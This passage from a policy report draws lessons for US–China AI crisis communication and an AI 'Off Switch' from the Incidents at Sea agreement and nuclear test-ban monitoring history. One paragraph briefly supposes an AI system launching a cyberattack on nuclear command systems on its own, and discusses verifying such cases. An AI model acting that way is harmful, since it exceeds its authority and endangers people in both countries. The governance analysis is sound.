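Ruhl proposes a text link that would address the problem of authority by using an acknowledgement in place of a formal reply. Freeman and McFarland think this could speed up a response, since a low-level official could offer some reassurance without committing the government. Ruhl also points out that a text-only system is easier to protect from damage, which would help in a conflict.

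In the 2016 case, the Chinese ship confirmed that it had received the American messages and then ignored them. An AI channel could reduce the risk of this happening again by requiring a further step after acknowledgement. For example, a named office could promise to send a first factual reply within six hours, even if only to say that it is still checking. The Chinese leadership could approve that step in advance, so that no junior officer had to decide anything during the emergency. The leadership could still order the office to stay silent, but the United States would then be able to see that the silence was deliberate.

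Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. These categories would suit the early hours of the shipping example, when officials know very little. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants named points of contact, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. He says the two sides could set these up without first building strategic trust, as long as both acknowledge that they are vulnerable. Agreed classes of incident would at least make it harder for either government to claim afterwards that it had not recognised a crisis.

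Melanie Sisson of Brookings would add a rule that only humans have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. If both governments adopted the rule and believed each other, an attack by an AI system acting alone would look more like an accident. But a dishonest government could use the rule to excuse a deliberate attack, so it would work better with some way to check whether an AI system really acted alone.

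Freeman and McFarland would put more effort into contacts that can survive a dispute. They suggest a nonpartisan American coordinator attached to the National Security Council, who would keep the same relationships when the president changes. The Geneva dialogue might have benefited from one. They also value unofficial meetings of retired officers and scholars. In 2020 the Pentagon learned of Chinese fears about the US election through such meetings, which helped Milley know what reassurance to offer. AI researchers in the two countries could likewise tell officials which kinds of accident worry the other side, well before anyone has to report one.

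## What the Incidents at Sea agreement changed between two navies

From May 1972, the Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA) required American and Soviet captains to refrain from specific dangerous acts. It went further than a hotline, which carries messages but leaves both governments free to act as they like. The two governments remained rivals, and their fleets kept following each other around the world.

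### The encounters of the 1960s

Until about 1960 the deadliest encounters were in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to take photographs and record radar signals, and Soviet forces shot some of them down. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) cites an estimate that the United States lost more than 200 airmen in such incidents. Satellites then took over much of this work, and the Soviet navy began to operate far from its own coast. It sent out intelligence ships disguised as trawlers, which manoeuvred aggressively around American aircraft carriers, according to McKinney's 2019 review of the historian David Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*. The trawlers were unarmed, so a collision with one was unlikely to start a battle, but by the late 1960s Soviet warships were taking similar risks.

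Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan as it tried to stop them from disrupting flights from the carrier USS *Hornet*. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012) dates the collision to May 1968. McKinney dates the clashes in that sea to 1967, which fits better because the U.S. Navy records that Washington invited Moscow to talks in the spring of 1968 after a series of incidents there. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes by the carrier USS *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea and crashed while attempting another, killing everyone on board. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement on 25 May 1972.

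Crews in both navies bumped the other side's ships, shone searchlights at their bridges, and aimed guns or fire-control radar at them as if about to attack. A captain who saw a gun swing towards his ship had very little time to decide whether the other crew was bluffing.

### Four years from proposal to signature

FAS dates the American proposal to March 1968, and the Navy's instruction dates it to April. Both dates are before the *Essex* crash. Moscow waited until November 1970 to accept, which surprised the Americans.

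Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the main reason Moscow changed its mind. Earlier in 1970 the Soviet navy had held an exercise called Okean with more than 200 ships, and the Americans had gone to watch. With that many vessels close together, a collision between two of them might have drawn in others before anyone in Moscow or Washington could intervene. A Soviet interpreter privately told the Americans that naval leaders also worried that some of their young captains might lack the maturity or skill to handle a ship so close to a rival.

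The Soviet Union also had more to lose from harassment at sea by then. Its intelligence ships and aircraft were operating off both American coasts, and American crews could harass them as easily as Soviet crews harassed American ones. Its growing merchant fleet was exposed too.

President Nixon's planned summit in Moscow gave the negotiators a deadline. According to Moss (2018), writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, the first round of talks took place in Moscow in October 1971, the same week the two governments announced that Nixon would visit the following May. Herbert Okun, deputy head of the American delegation, concluded that they now had a deal because "leaders want to sign agreements at summits". The second round took place in Washington days before Nixon left for Moscow.

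The hotline took about six months from proposal to signature, and INCSEA took more than four years. Governments that wait for a run of accidents before they start talking about rules may need years more to finish, which is an argument for starting early on AI. But Moscow became interested only because of those accidents and because it had a growing fleet of its own to worry about.

### The rules, article by article

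The agreement is short. The table gives its main provisions in plain terms, drawing on Pedrozo and FAS.

| Provision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Article II | Captains follow the international rules for preventing collisions, in letter and spirit |
| Article III, keeping clear | Ships near each other stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, and do not hinder the other side's formations or ships that are launching aircraft or refuelling |
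| Article III, surveillance | Ships may watch the other side, but from a safe distance and without "embarrassing or endangering" the ship they are watching |
| Article III, threats | Crews do not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges |
| Article IV | Pilots approach the other side's ships and aircraft with caution, and do not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them |
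| Article VI | Each side gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft |
| Complaints | The navies exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés |
| Review | Delegations meet every year to discuss how the agreement is working |

Article III also requires ships to signal what they are about to do. In 1974 the two navies adopted their own code to supplement the international one. A captain first sends a signal meaning that the next ones come from this code, then the signals for his message. The code lets captains with no common language tell each other their intentions by flags, flashing light or radio.

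The U.S. Navy tells its officers that complaints made through the attachés "are not diplomatic protests" and should not be called that. It considers the most convincing evidence to be video with part of the American ship in the foreground for perspective. The wake may help show who turned towards whom. Close-ups taken for intelligence are of little use as evidence. To prove that a crew aimed a gun, the video has to show the gun moving. The American unit involved also has to write a report when the Russians complain.

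At the first review, in May 1973, the two sides negotiated a protocol that forbade simulated attacks on each other's non-military ships.

### What the negotiators left out

INCSEA did not limit how many ships either navy could build, what weapons they carried or where on the high seas they could go. It covered submarines only on the surface, so it left out each navy's underwater pursuit of the other's submarines. It created no inspectors and set no penalties, and only a pilot's own service could punish him for breaking the rules.

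The Soviet delegation wanted fixed distances within which neither side could approach the other. The Americans refused, and the Soviets settled for general rules and a promise that the two sides could return to the question, which they have never resolved. In 2016 a former Russian admiral who chaired the Duma's defence committee complained that the agreement still did not specify how close a ship or aircraft may come.

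A fixed distance is easier to enforce than an instruction to stay "well clear". It also restricts safe operations, and Pedrozo saw it as a way to push surveillance ever further away. The United States therefore accepted rules about how its forces behaved near the Soviet fleet but not a fixed limit on how close they could come. A cap on the size of AI training runs is much more like the fixed distance that Washington refused than the conduct rules it signed.

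A later agreement of this type suggests a compromise. Under a protocol published by the UK government (2021), British and Russian ships must contact each other when they come within two nautical miles in daylight, or three at night or in poor visibility, but they may still come closer. The equivalent for AI would be a FLOP total above which a government must notify its rival of a training run, much as Ruhl proposes, but may still go ahead with it.

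### Did incidents fall?

Pedrozo writes that incidents dropped from one hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement. For these figures he cites a 2009 article about confrontations with China, written by the retired American rear admiral Eric McVadon, rather than a US Navy tally. Pedrozo does not explain who counted the incidents or how serious an encounter had to be to qualify. The numbers may be roughly right, but they are too weak to show how much INCSEA achieved.

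Other things were changing at the same time. Redden and Saunders report that maritime incidents fell markedly from late 1968 through 1969, before the two sides had agreed to talk, and rose again in 1970. American complaints were one cause of that earlier fall, so part of the effect may have come from objecting loudly. Relations between the superpowers were also improving in 1972. The Vietnam War had brought the two fleets close together in Asian waters, and American forces left Vietnam in 1973, within a year of the agreement. But the Soviet navy was still growing, which by itself should have produced more encounters.

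Nearly all the evidence is also American. McKinney accepts Winkler's conclusion that incidents became much rarer and less severe after 1972, but notes that Winkler interviewed or wrote to almost every important American and used virtually no Russian sources. Soviet officers may have had their own lists of American offences. They may also have seen some encounters as deliberate signals to Washington. If so, the fall in incidents might mean that Moscow had less to signal.

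The more persuasive evidence is that particular practices stopped after a complaint. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, told reporters in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment began to look like a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets had also complained about how American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers flying towards American exercises, and the Americans changed their procedures. Lehman had reasons to praise an agreement that his own service ran, but he was a hawk on the Soviet navy and admitted that the Americans had made a concession. INCSEA probably made encounters safer, though nobody can say by what percentage.

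### Four tests of the agreement

#### The Mediterranean, 1973

In October 1973 Israel was again at war with Egypt and Syria, and the superpowers sent nearly 150 warships to the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposite sides. Pedrozo reports that no serious incidents occurred. INCSEA addressed the danger that a captain would start a battle nobody had ordered. It did not prevent the two fleets from gathering, and it could not have stopped either one from attacking on orders. The captains also had an obvious reason of their own to be careful that month, so we can credit the agreement only in part.

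#### The USS *Harlan County*, 1980

In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the US Navy sent the landing ship USS *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans counted six Soviet violations of the agreement between 11 and 18 April and two more incidents by 26 April, and complained to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. The agreement's yearly review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May.

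The head of the US Navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, considered postponing the review meeting, as Winkler recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. Pentagon officials had already considered delaying it or moving it to a neutral city because of Afghanistan. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against both ideas, because Moscow could treat a postponement as a breach and demand to renegotiate the whole agreement. The review was also the place to seek redress for violations, and the Americans now had eight to discuss.

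Cifrino won, and the delegation went to Moscow on time, but it declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital to show its displeasure. The Soviet officers were offended and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The reviews continued in the same frugal style through Ronald Reagan's first years in office. In 1981, the Soviet visitors' outings included a trip to a home and garden store in Virginia.

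The American officials nearly gave up the meeting when it was most useful to them. They went ahead because the date was fixed and a lawyer had warned them what would follow if they missed it. The US–China AI dialogue has a promised month for its next exchange, but no yearly obligation that either side could accuse the other of breaking.

#### The search for a Korean airliner, 1983

After a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September 1983, Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreck. The US Navy complained through the INCSEA procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Americans told the Soviets to "cut it out" if the agreement meant anything, "and they did". Winkler writes in *Trust Began with a Lie* that an American admiral found the Soviet delegation eager to repair the damage at the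 following year's review. This is probably the clearest case of the rules changing Soviet behaviour, because the harassment stopped even though relations were terrible.

#### The Black Sea, 1988

On 12 February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American warships *Caron* and *Yorktown* off Crimea. The Americans were there to assert a right of innocent passage, which allows ships to cross another country's territorial sea if they do nothing threatening. Moscow held that foreign warships needed permission to do so.

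Pedrozo lists this episode among the problems with INCSEA, but the agreement applies only outside territorial waters, so it did not bind the frigates there. The episode shows that the Soviet navy would still ram a ship when its government wanted to object. At the INCSEA review that summer, a Soviet admiral called such American operations "unnecessarily provocative". His American counterpart, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and afterwards recommended that the United States back off.

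In September 1989, at Jackson Hole in Wyoming, the Soviet Union accepted that warships may make innocent passage without giving notice or asking permission. McKinney describes this as half of an unspoken bargain, the other half being that the United States no longer felt a need to assert this right by sailing close to the Soviet coast. Earlier that year the two militaries had signed an agreement on dangerous military activities, modelled on INCSEA. It covered encounters on land and in territorial waters, including accidental border crossings, hazardous use of lasers and interference with command networks. INCSEA led to this further agreement after 17 years, whereas Schelling complained that the hotline led to few further preparations.

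### Why two hostile navies kept to it

Collisions endangered both sides. A Soviet captain who cut across the bow of an American destroyer risked his own ship and crew as well as the Americans. By the 1970s both navies were also gathering intelligence in much the same way, so each wanted its ships to watch the other's without getting rammed, and INCSEA let them keep doing so more safely.

The people who met for the annual reviews knew the work. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American side at the first review, told his delegation not to brag, to take no interest in secrets and to admit that the Russians could be right. An airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel falsely told him that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people that Weinel was an honest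 man.

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones titled a 1985 article on INCSEA *A Quiet Success For Arms Control*, and the lack of publicity seems to have contributed to that success. Winkler's 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute describes a stamp the US Navy used to mark papers for the reviews as being for American and Soviet eyes only. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and promise to punish him. The admiral would have found that much harder in front of reporters.

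Each navy could also retaliate quickly, without going through a court or a treaty body. If Soviet ships harassed an American carrier one week, American ships could harass a Soviet cruiser the next. Each navy also had a reason to listen to the other's complaints if it wanted its own heard.

American delegates noticed that Soviet naval officers had their own reason to protect the arrangement. No other Soviet service had such a relationship with its American counterpart, and the relationship helped the navy's standing at home, where the army had always dominated.

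This history is relevant to the suspicion that safety rules embolden the stronger side. After 1972 the United States kept its ships in waters near the Soviet Union, and from 1979 it challenged Soviet claims at sea more aggressively. The riskiest of those challenges, off Crimea, took place where INCSEA gave no protection, so the agreement is unlikely to have encouraged it. But American surveillance continued, with fewer collisions to discourage it. This suited Moscow because it was conducting surveillance too.

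### The agreement with Russia today

The two navies kept up the reviews with some interruptions. In 1985 US defence secretary Caspar Weinberger delayed one from May to November after a Soviet soldier killed an American officer in East Germany. Moss mentions later breaks of several years. The navies met each summer from 2016 to 2019 and missed 2020 because of the pandemic. They met again in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

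That appears to be the last public review. Neither government seems to have announced one for any year from 2022 to 2026, or said that the reviews are over. The agreement was still in place when Winkler wrote about it in 2023. According to gCaptain (2026), the two governments agreed in February 2026 to restore high-level military contacts, which had been suspended since autumn 2021. The navies may therefore meet again, but they have not announced a date.

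Regular meetings had not prevented a decline in behaviour. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, and in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. Winkler called the 2016 incidents rare hiccups in a 44-year record, but they look more serious given the years without a review that followed. The meetings continued after the invasion of Afghanistan, but so far they seem not to have survived the invasion of Ukraine.

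Russia still has similar agreements with many NATO members and has offered one to Denmark. The Russian embassy in Copenhagen announced in October 2026 that Denmark had refused (Kartashov, *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов на море*, 2026). The embassy complained that a Danish military helicopter had come within 10 metres of a Russian warship in June. In September a Russian corvette fired two red flares towards another Danish helicopter, the kind of act that INCSEA forbids between Americans and Russians. Even a government that faces a real danger of collisions may not want to sign such an agreement with Moscow in wartime.

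### The 1998 and 2014 agreements with China

The United States and China have had a forum somewhat like the INCSEA review since January 1998, when their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. The American negotiators kept the words "incidents at sea" out of its title because they thought the phrase belonged to the Cold War. They also left out detailed rules, so the agreement has no signal code and is vaguer than INCSEA about what a captain may not do.

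Later agreements filled most of these gaps. In 2000 a group of Pacific navies introduced the Code for Unalerted Encounters at Sea, a voluntary set of signals and safety procedures, and 21 navies reaffirmed it at a meeting in China in April 2014. That November the American and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum on rules of behaviour for air and sea encounters. Its rules for ships reused INCSEA's language on simulated attacks, and the two countries added an annex on aircraft in 2015. On paper, the American and Chinese militaries now have nearly everything the Soviet and American navies had.

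#### Pedrozo's objections

Pete Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain and lawyer who worked on the 1998 negotiations, argued in 2012 that an Incidents at Sea agreement with China would be "a recipe for disaster". Two of his objections are still strong.

The first concerns the law of the sea. A coastal state controls fishing, oil and other resources in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from shore. The United States, like most countries, holds that foreign military ships and aircraft may operate and collect intelligence there without permission. China treats such surveillance as hostile and claims a right to restrict it. The United States and the Soviet Union mostly agreed about the freedom of the seas, so they could negotiate how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other. Pedrozo expected China to use any negotiation to demand stand-off distances,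 then to push American surveillance out of the zone.

His other objection is that INCSEA binds navies, while many of the vessels that harassed American ships were not naval. On 8 March 2009 a Chinese navy intelligence ship, two patrol vessels from civilian agencies and two cargo ships surrounded the USNS *Impeccable*, an unarmed American surveillance ship. The cargo ships tried to snag the sonar cable it was towing, then stopped in front of it, forcing it to make an emergency halt. The Chinese navy ship took no direct part. Pedrozo thinks an agreement between the two militaries would not have prevented this. The 1973 protocol had protected merchant ships from warships, but here merchant ships were harassing a naval vessel on their government's behalf. An agreement between defence ministries, like that of 2014, does not bind civilian vessels, and an AI agreement that bound governments but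 not private AI companies would have a similar gap.

Pedrozo also objected that an INCSEA would treat China's navy as the equal of America's, which it clearly was not at the time. That argument is much weaker now. China had no aircraft carrier in service when he wrote, but it has since built the world's largest navy by number of ships.

#### Rules that one side has a reason to break

Redden and Saunders, writing in the same year, agreed that better rules would not solve the problem, because the existing ones were already clear enough to prevent collisions and Chinese forces sometimes ignored them on purpose. Like Freeman and McFarland, they thought Beijing preferred to leave American surveillance dangerous, and they compared this to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". A Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about the safety of its people but "about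 national security more". The Soviet navy had wanted fewer accidents, whereas China could benefit from the risk of one.

The experience since 2014 mostly supports them. Winkler concluded in 2023 that dangerous encounters were continuing although the United States and China had copied most of INCSEA's provisions. He thinks this is partly because each side now tends to publish accusations and video of the other's conduct, which makes a Chinese admiral unlikely ever to admit to bad flying. Another reason he gives is that the agreements with China are between defence ministries rather than governments, and Chinese leaders have repeatedly ordered the ministry to break off contacts, often over Taiwan. Winkler would like the two presidents to sign a new agreement at a summit, as in 1972. That might make the meetings harder to cancel, but it would not change what China wants from the encounters.

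China's interests could change, however. Redden and Saunders expected that over 10 to 15 years a larger Chinese navy, active far from home, would come to value the same protections the Soviet navy had wanted. Most of that time has now passed. The Soviet Union also changed its position on innocent passage in 1989, which shows that legal disagreements can end. McKinney suggests a similar bargain for the South China Sea, in which China would openly acknowledge the right of passage and the United States would quietly stop exercising it for show.

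The consultations with China are more active than those with Russia. Officers met in Honolulu in November 2025, in Hawaii again in May 2026, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a separate working group on crisis communication also met in Washington at the beginning of November. In Shanghai the two sides reviewed how they had carried out the 2014 rules over the past year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The notice gives no number of incidents and mentions no case in which a navy changed its conduct, so it shows little more than that the two sides are meeting.

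Godek and Elmgren model their proposed AI dialogue on the 1998 US–China agreement, so that agreement's weaknesses matter for AI too. Pedrozo complains that Chinese delegates used the maritime meetings to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan. They could use an AI dialogue to protest against export controls on chips. The INCSEA delegations avoided this problem because both wanted to talk about ships.

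Rules of conduct for AI would therefore have the best chance where both governments fear the same accident. Sisson's proposed rule on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems might meet that condition, since a mistake could kill people in both countries. But violations would be harder to attribute than they were under INCSEA. A captain could usually see and film the ship that cut across his bow, while a government under cyberattack may not know for days whose system was responsible.

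## Test-ban monitoring built before the ban

INCSEA relied on captains to watch each other at close range. A nuclear test ban, like an AI halt, needs instruments that can detect violations on the other side of the world. Scientists began building such instruments almost forty years before governments agreed on a complete ban, which makes test-ban monitoring the closest precedent for an Off Switch. However, it is a precedent only for monitoring, and some of the instruments were developed after governments had accepted a limit.

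### Controls first or ban first

From 1946 the United States held that an arms agreement without a working control system was worthless. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. By 1957 both governments thought a test ban might be a small enough step to break the impasse. Washington wanted scientists from both sides to design a monitoring system before political talks. Khrushchev suspected a delaying tactic and said technical experts could not solve a political problem.

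President Eisenhower replied in April 1958 that "with the practicalities already worked out, the political agreement could begin to operate" soon after signature. Supporters of an Off Switch could use this argument almost unchanged. Khrushchev gave way in May. But as *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales 1996) points out, Moscow took the technical talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while Washington saw them as a way to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

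That ambiguity helped bring the experts together, but it caused trouble as soon as they finished. Talks on an Off Switch could begin with the same misunderstanding if one government saw a chip register as the first stage of a halt and the other saw it as research.

### The 1958 experts and their control posts

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. One Western team of Americans, Britons, French and Canadians faced separate delegations from the Soviet Union and three of its allies, as Scoville recounts in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected a purely technical meeting, and his department sent only three junior observers, while the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat.

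The scientists agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and under water. Underground tests were much harder. A deep explosion can trap its own radioactive debris, so distant stations have only seismic waves to go on, and earthquakes produce those too. The experts had data from just one such test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

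The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts, or staffed monitoring stations, and thought existing earthquake stations would be enough to monitor underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton and above would take about 650 stations. Sir William Penney, who led the British scientists, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. He expected this system to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unidentified events, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

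The conference recommended a system based on Penney's plan and called it "workable and effective", but did not settle who could order an inspection. Western delegates wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection. The Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

The two sides soon stopped agreeing on the science. American tests in Nevada that October suggested that the system would reliably identify explosions only from about 20 kilotons upwards, not five. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. Barth found that when experts from the two sides met again in November 1959, their positions divided entirely by nationality. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists' final estimate was 3,000.

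Barth found no evidence that the American scientists had instructions to disagree, or that the Soviet scientists did not believe their own arguments. Although he favoured a ban, the American physicist Hans Bethe helped present a theory that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The data were so limited that scientists could sincerely reach the conclusions that suited their governments.

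The experts met before the diplomats did, but each government already knew whether it wanted the ban or the controls first, and the scientists disagreed along the same lines. American and Chinese engineers could divide the same way over how often a chip monitor would raise a false alarm. That would be more likely if all the test data came from one country's hardware, much as the underground data in 1959 came from American explosions.

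### Vela Uniform and the worldwide seismograph network

The dispute greatly increased funding for seismology. In March 1959 an American panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner reported that better instruments could recover much of the lost capability. It recommended spending about $18 million a year on improvements, plus $12 million a year for two years on experimental explosions. Pure seismology in the United States had been receiving about $0.7 million a year. The government accepted the figure for seismology, and according to Barth, the field's research funding rose more than thirtyfold.

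The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency ran the resulting programme, called Vela. Vela Uniform, the part that dealt with underground explosions, paid for the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, which the US Coast and Geodetic Survey set up in the early 1960s. The network grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States, and all recorded in the same format on photographic paper. Researchers in other countries could obtain copies of the records, which helped to establish the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates.

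Vela soon corrected some of the figures used in the dispute. Analysts had estimated from old records that the Soviet Union had 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, the size they then associated with a test of about 20 kilotons. Better data lowered the estimate to 40. In May 1962 several of the new stations detected a French underground test in Algeria from far away, an encouraging sign for monitoring Soviet tests from outside the country.

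The United States built all this without a treaty because it wanted better methods for the test-ban talks and needed to know about Soviet underground tests whether or not the talks succeeded. The work did not require Moscow's agreement, so Vela is a good precedent for the parts of an Off Switch that one government can build alone, such as records of its own chip exports or satellite searches for large data centres. It provides little evidence about whether a rival will open its buildings to inspectors.

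Cost estimates were as unreliable as the seismic ones. In 1960 a study for the Pentagon estimated that 21 control posts in the Soviet Union would cost between $1 billion and $5 billion. Its plan turned out to include large airfields and hired icebreakers, and officials discarded it a few weeks later.

### Twenty inspections or three

The two sides came fairly close to agreeing on instruments. In May 1960 the United States asked for 21 control posts on Soviet territory, and Soviet negotiators proposed 15. Staffing was a bigger problem. In February 1959 Moscow had objected to international staff at posts in the nuclear powers and even in countries such as India and Sweden, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva*. Moscow also believed the West would use inspections for spying.

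The table shows how many inspections a year each side would accept in the Soviet Union, based on Richards and Zavales.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 20 | No number |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than before, no number | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |

The American number fell partly because of Vela. By 1962 its data implied only 10 to 15 unexplained events of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union each year. The Cuban missile crisis then made both governments more flexible.

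The Soviet Union became willing to accept sealed automatic stations, nicknamed black boxes, which three American and three Soviet scientists had suggested at an unofficial conference in London. The United States thought seven might be enough, but when talks ended in January 1963, the Soviet Union would accept only three. The United States also would not accept the boxes as a complete replacement for inspections. They resemble the proposed AI chips that report on their own use, since both are meant to reduce the need for foreign inspectors.

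In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on banning underground nuclear tests and agreed to ban all others. The treaty contained no monitoring provisions because each government expected to rely on its own instruments.

Richards and Zavales think that Congress would probably have rejected a complete test ban even if the negotiators had found a number of inspections that Moscow could accept. The American military chiefs supported the partial ban on the condition that an extensive programme of underground tests continued.

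Mistaken technical estimates still made the case against a ban look stronger than it was. In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s the figure was about zero.

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the end of the 1960s, American monitoring had reached the standard Washington wanted in 1963. They estimate that the 1958 network, which nobody built, would have done about ten times better than that standard. This is a strong argument for building verification early, because negotiators with a working network could have argued about records instead of guesses. But better monitoring removed only one of the objections to a complete ban, and the superpowers went on testing underground for more than two decades after the monitoring was good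 enough.

### Twenty years of trials by the Group of Scientific Experts

In July 1976, before political negotiations on a complete ban had resumed, the multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to specify an international monitoring system. Ola Dahlman, a Swedish seismologist who chaired the group, recounts its history in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013) and stresses that its work was neither a substitute for negotiations "nor a commitment to commence such negotiations".

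The group met for four weeks a year for two decades. For political reasons its mandate covered only seismic monitoring. By 1978 it had a basic design for a network of more than 50 stations around the world, with a system for exchanging data and international centres to process it. Participating governments paid for their own experts, stations and computers, and hundreds of people worked on the system between meetings.

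Many small trials and three large ones followed. In the first large trial, in late 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries reported measurements from their recordings, mostly of earthquakes, to experimental data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Soviet and American scientists were running centres for the same experiment about a year after the Korean airliner was shot down. The second large trial, in 1991, added a centre in Canberra, some digital data and direct links between the centres' computers.

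The results led the group to simplify the design. About 50 primary stations would send digital data continuously, about 100 auxiliary stations would send data on request, and one centre would replace the four. The third trial tested this arrangement from 1995 with 60 countries and a centre in Washington. It continued while the permanent system started up in Vienna, and the Washington centre closed in March 2000.

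Dahlman is describing his own project, but his main claim is easy to check. The seismic part of today's International Monitoring System has the two-tier structure that the group tested, and the Vienna staff took over the group's analysis methods and software. This is the clearest case of rivals working together to build the means of verifying a restraint before they had agreed to it.

The group's link to an official conference gave governments a reason to invest, and the lack of any commitment made it safe for them to take part. The group had only two chairmen in 20 years, so its plans did not change with every new appointment. American and Chinese specialists could copy much of this for AI by running agreed trials of ways to check what a data centre is doing. Earthquakes gave seismologists thousands of practice signals that weren't secret, an advantage AI specialists would lack. A realistic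 trial in a data centre would have to use a company's hardware and perhaps its work.

The trials alone did not bring forward the CTBT negotiations, which began only in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended and 16 years after the group had its basic design. Once negotiations began, the preparation helped diplomats finish the text in less than three years, without having to repeat the arguments of 1959 from the beginning.

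### American seismometers in Kazakhstan, 1986

Private citizens arranged the next advance in monitoring. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near each country's main nuclear test site. American seismologists opened their first station in Kazakhstan that July, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk. The council raised the American share of the funding from private donors. Scientists on both sides received the recordings.

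The US government had not asked for the project and was not sure how to respond. *Listening for the bomb* applies to the American response the approach of *Essence of Decision*, in which the political scientist Graham Allison challenged the habit of treating a government as one person weighing options. The approach suits the episode because some officials saw a useful opening while others saw Soviet propaganda for a test ban that the Reagan administration did not want.

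The sceptics were partly right, because the Soviet Union had suspended its tests in August 1985 and the stations at first had no nuclear explosions to record. When Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, the Soviet government required the Americans to switch off their instruments during each one. The project still produced useful science. It showed that the sites were quiet and that the local rock carried seismic waves well, which suggested that stations inside the country could detect quite small explosions.

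Its political effect was probably greater. Soviet negotiators had spent decades treating foreign monitoring on their soil as espionage, and now American scientists were doing it with official permission. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, already wanted a test ban and had a reason to show that it could be verified. The trust between the scientists grew from working together after permission was granted.

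A university or nonprofit could try something similar by putting monitoring equipment in a Chinese or American data centre, which would require little from either government. But the same limit might apply, with the host welcoming the equipment only until an important training run began.

### Two measured explosions in 1988

The governments went further in the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion at the test site in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk. The two governments paid for the experiment and exchanged the results.

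The United States and the Soviet Union were trying to settle an argument over the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped tests at 150 kilotons. Neither had ratified it, though both said they were observing it, and American officials had accused Moscow of testing above the cap. The Americans wanted to measure explosions with a cable in a hole near the bomb. The speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable gives the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred to measure seismic waves from a distance. Their joint experiment used both methods.

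A direct measurement mattered because seismic waves from the Soviet site were stronger than those from an equal explosion in Nevada. Richards and Zavales give a formula for each site. An analyst who used the Nevada formula for a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would estimate its size at about 470 kilotons. American analysts already allowed for part of this difference, but they disagreed about how much to allow. The 1988 experiment let them measure the size of a Soviet explosion at the test site.

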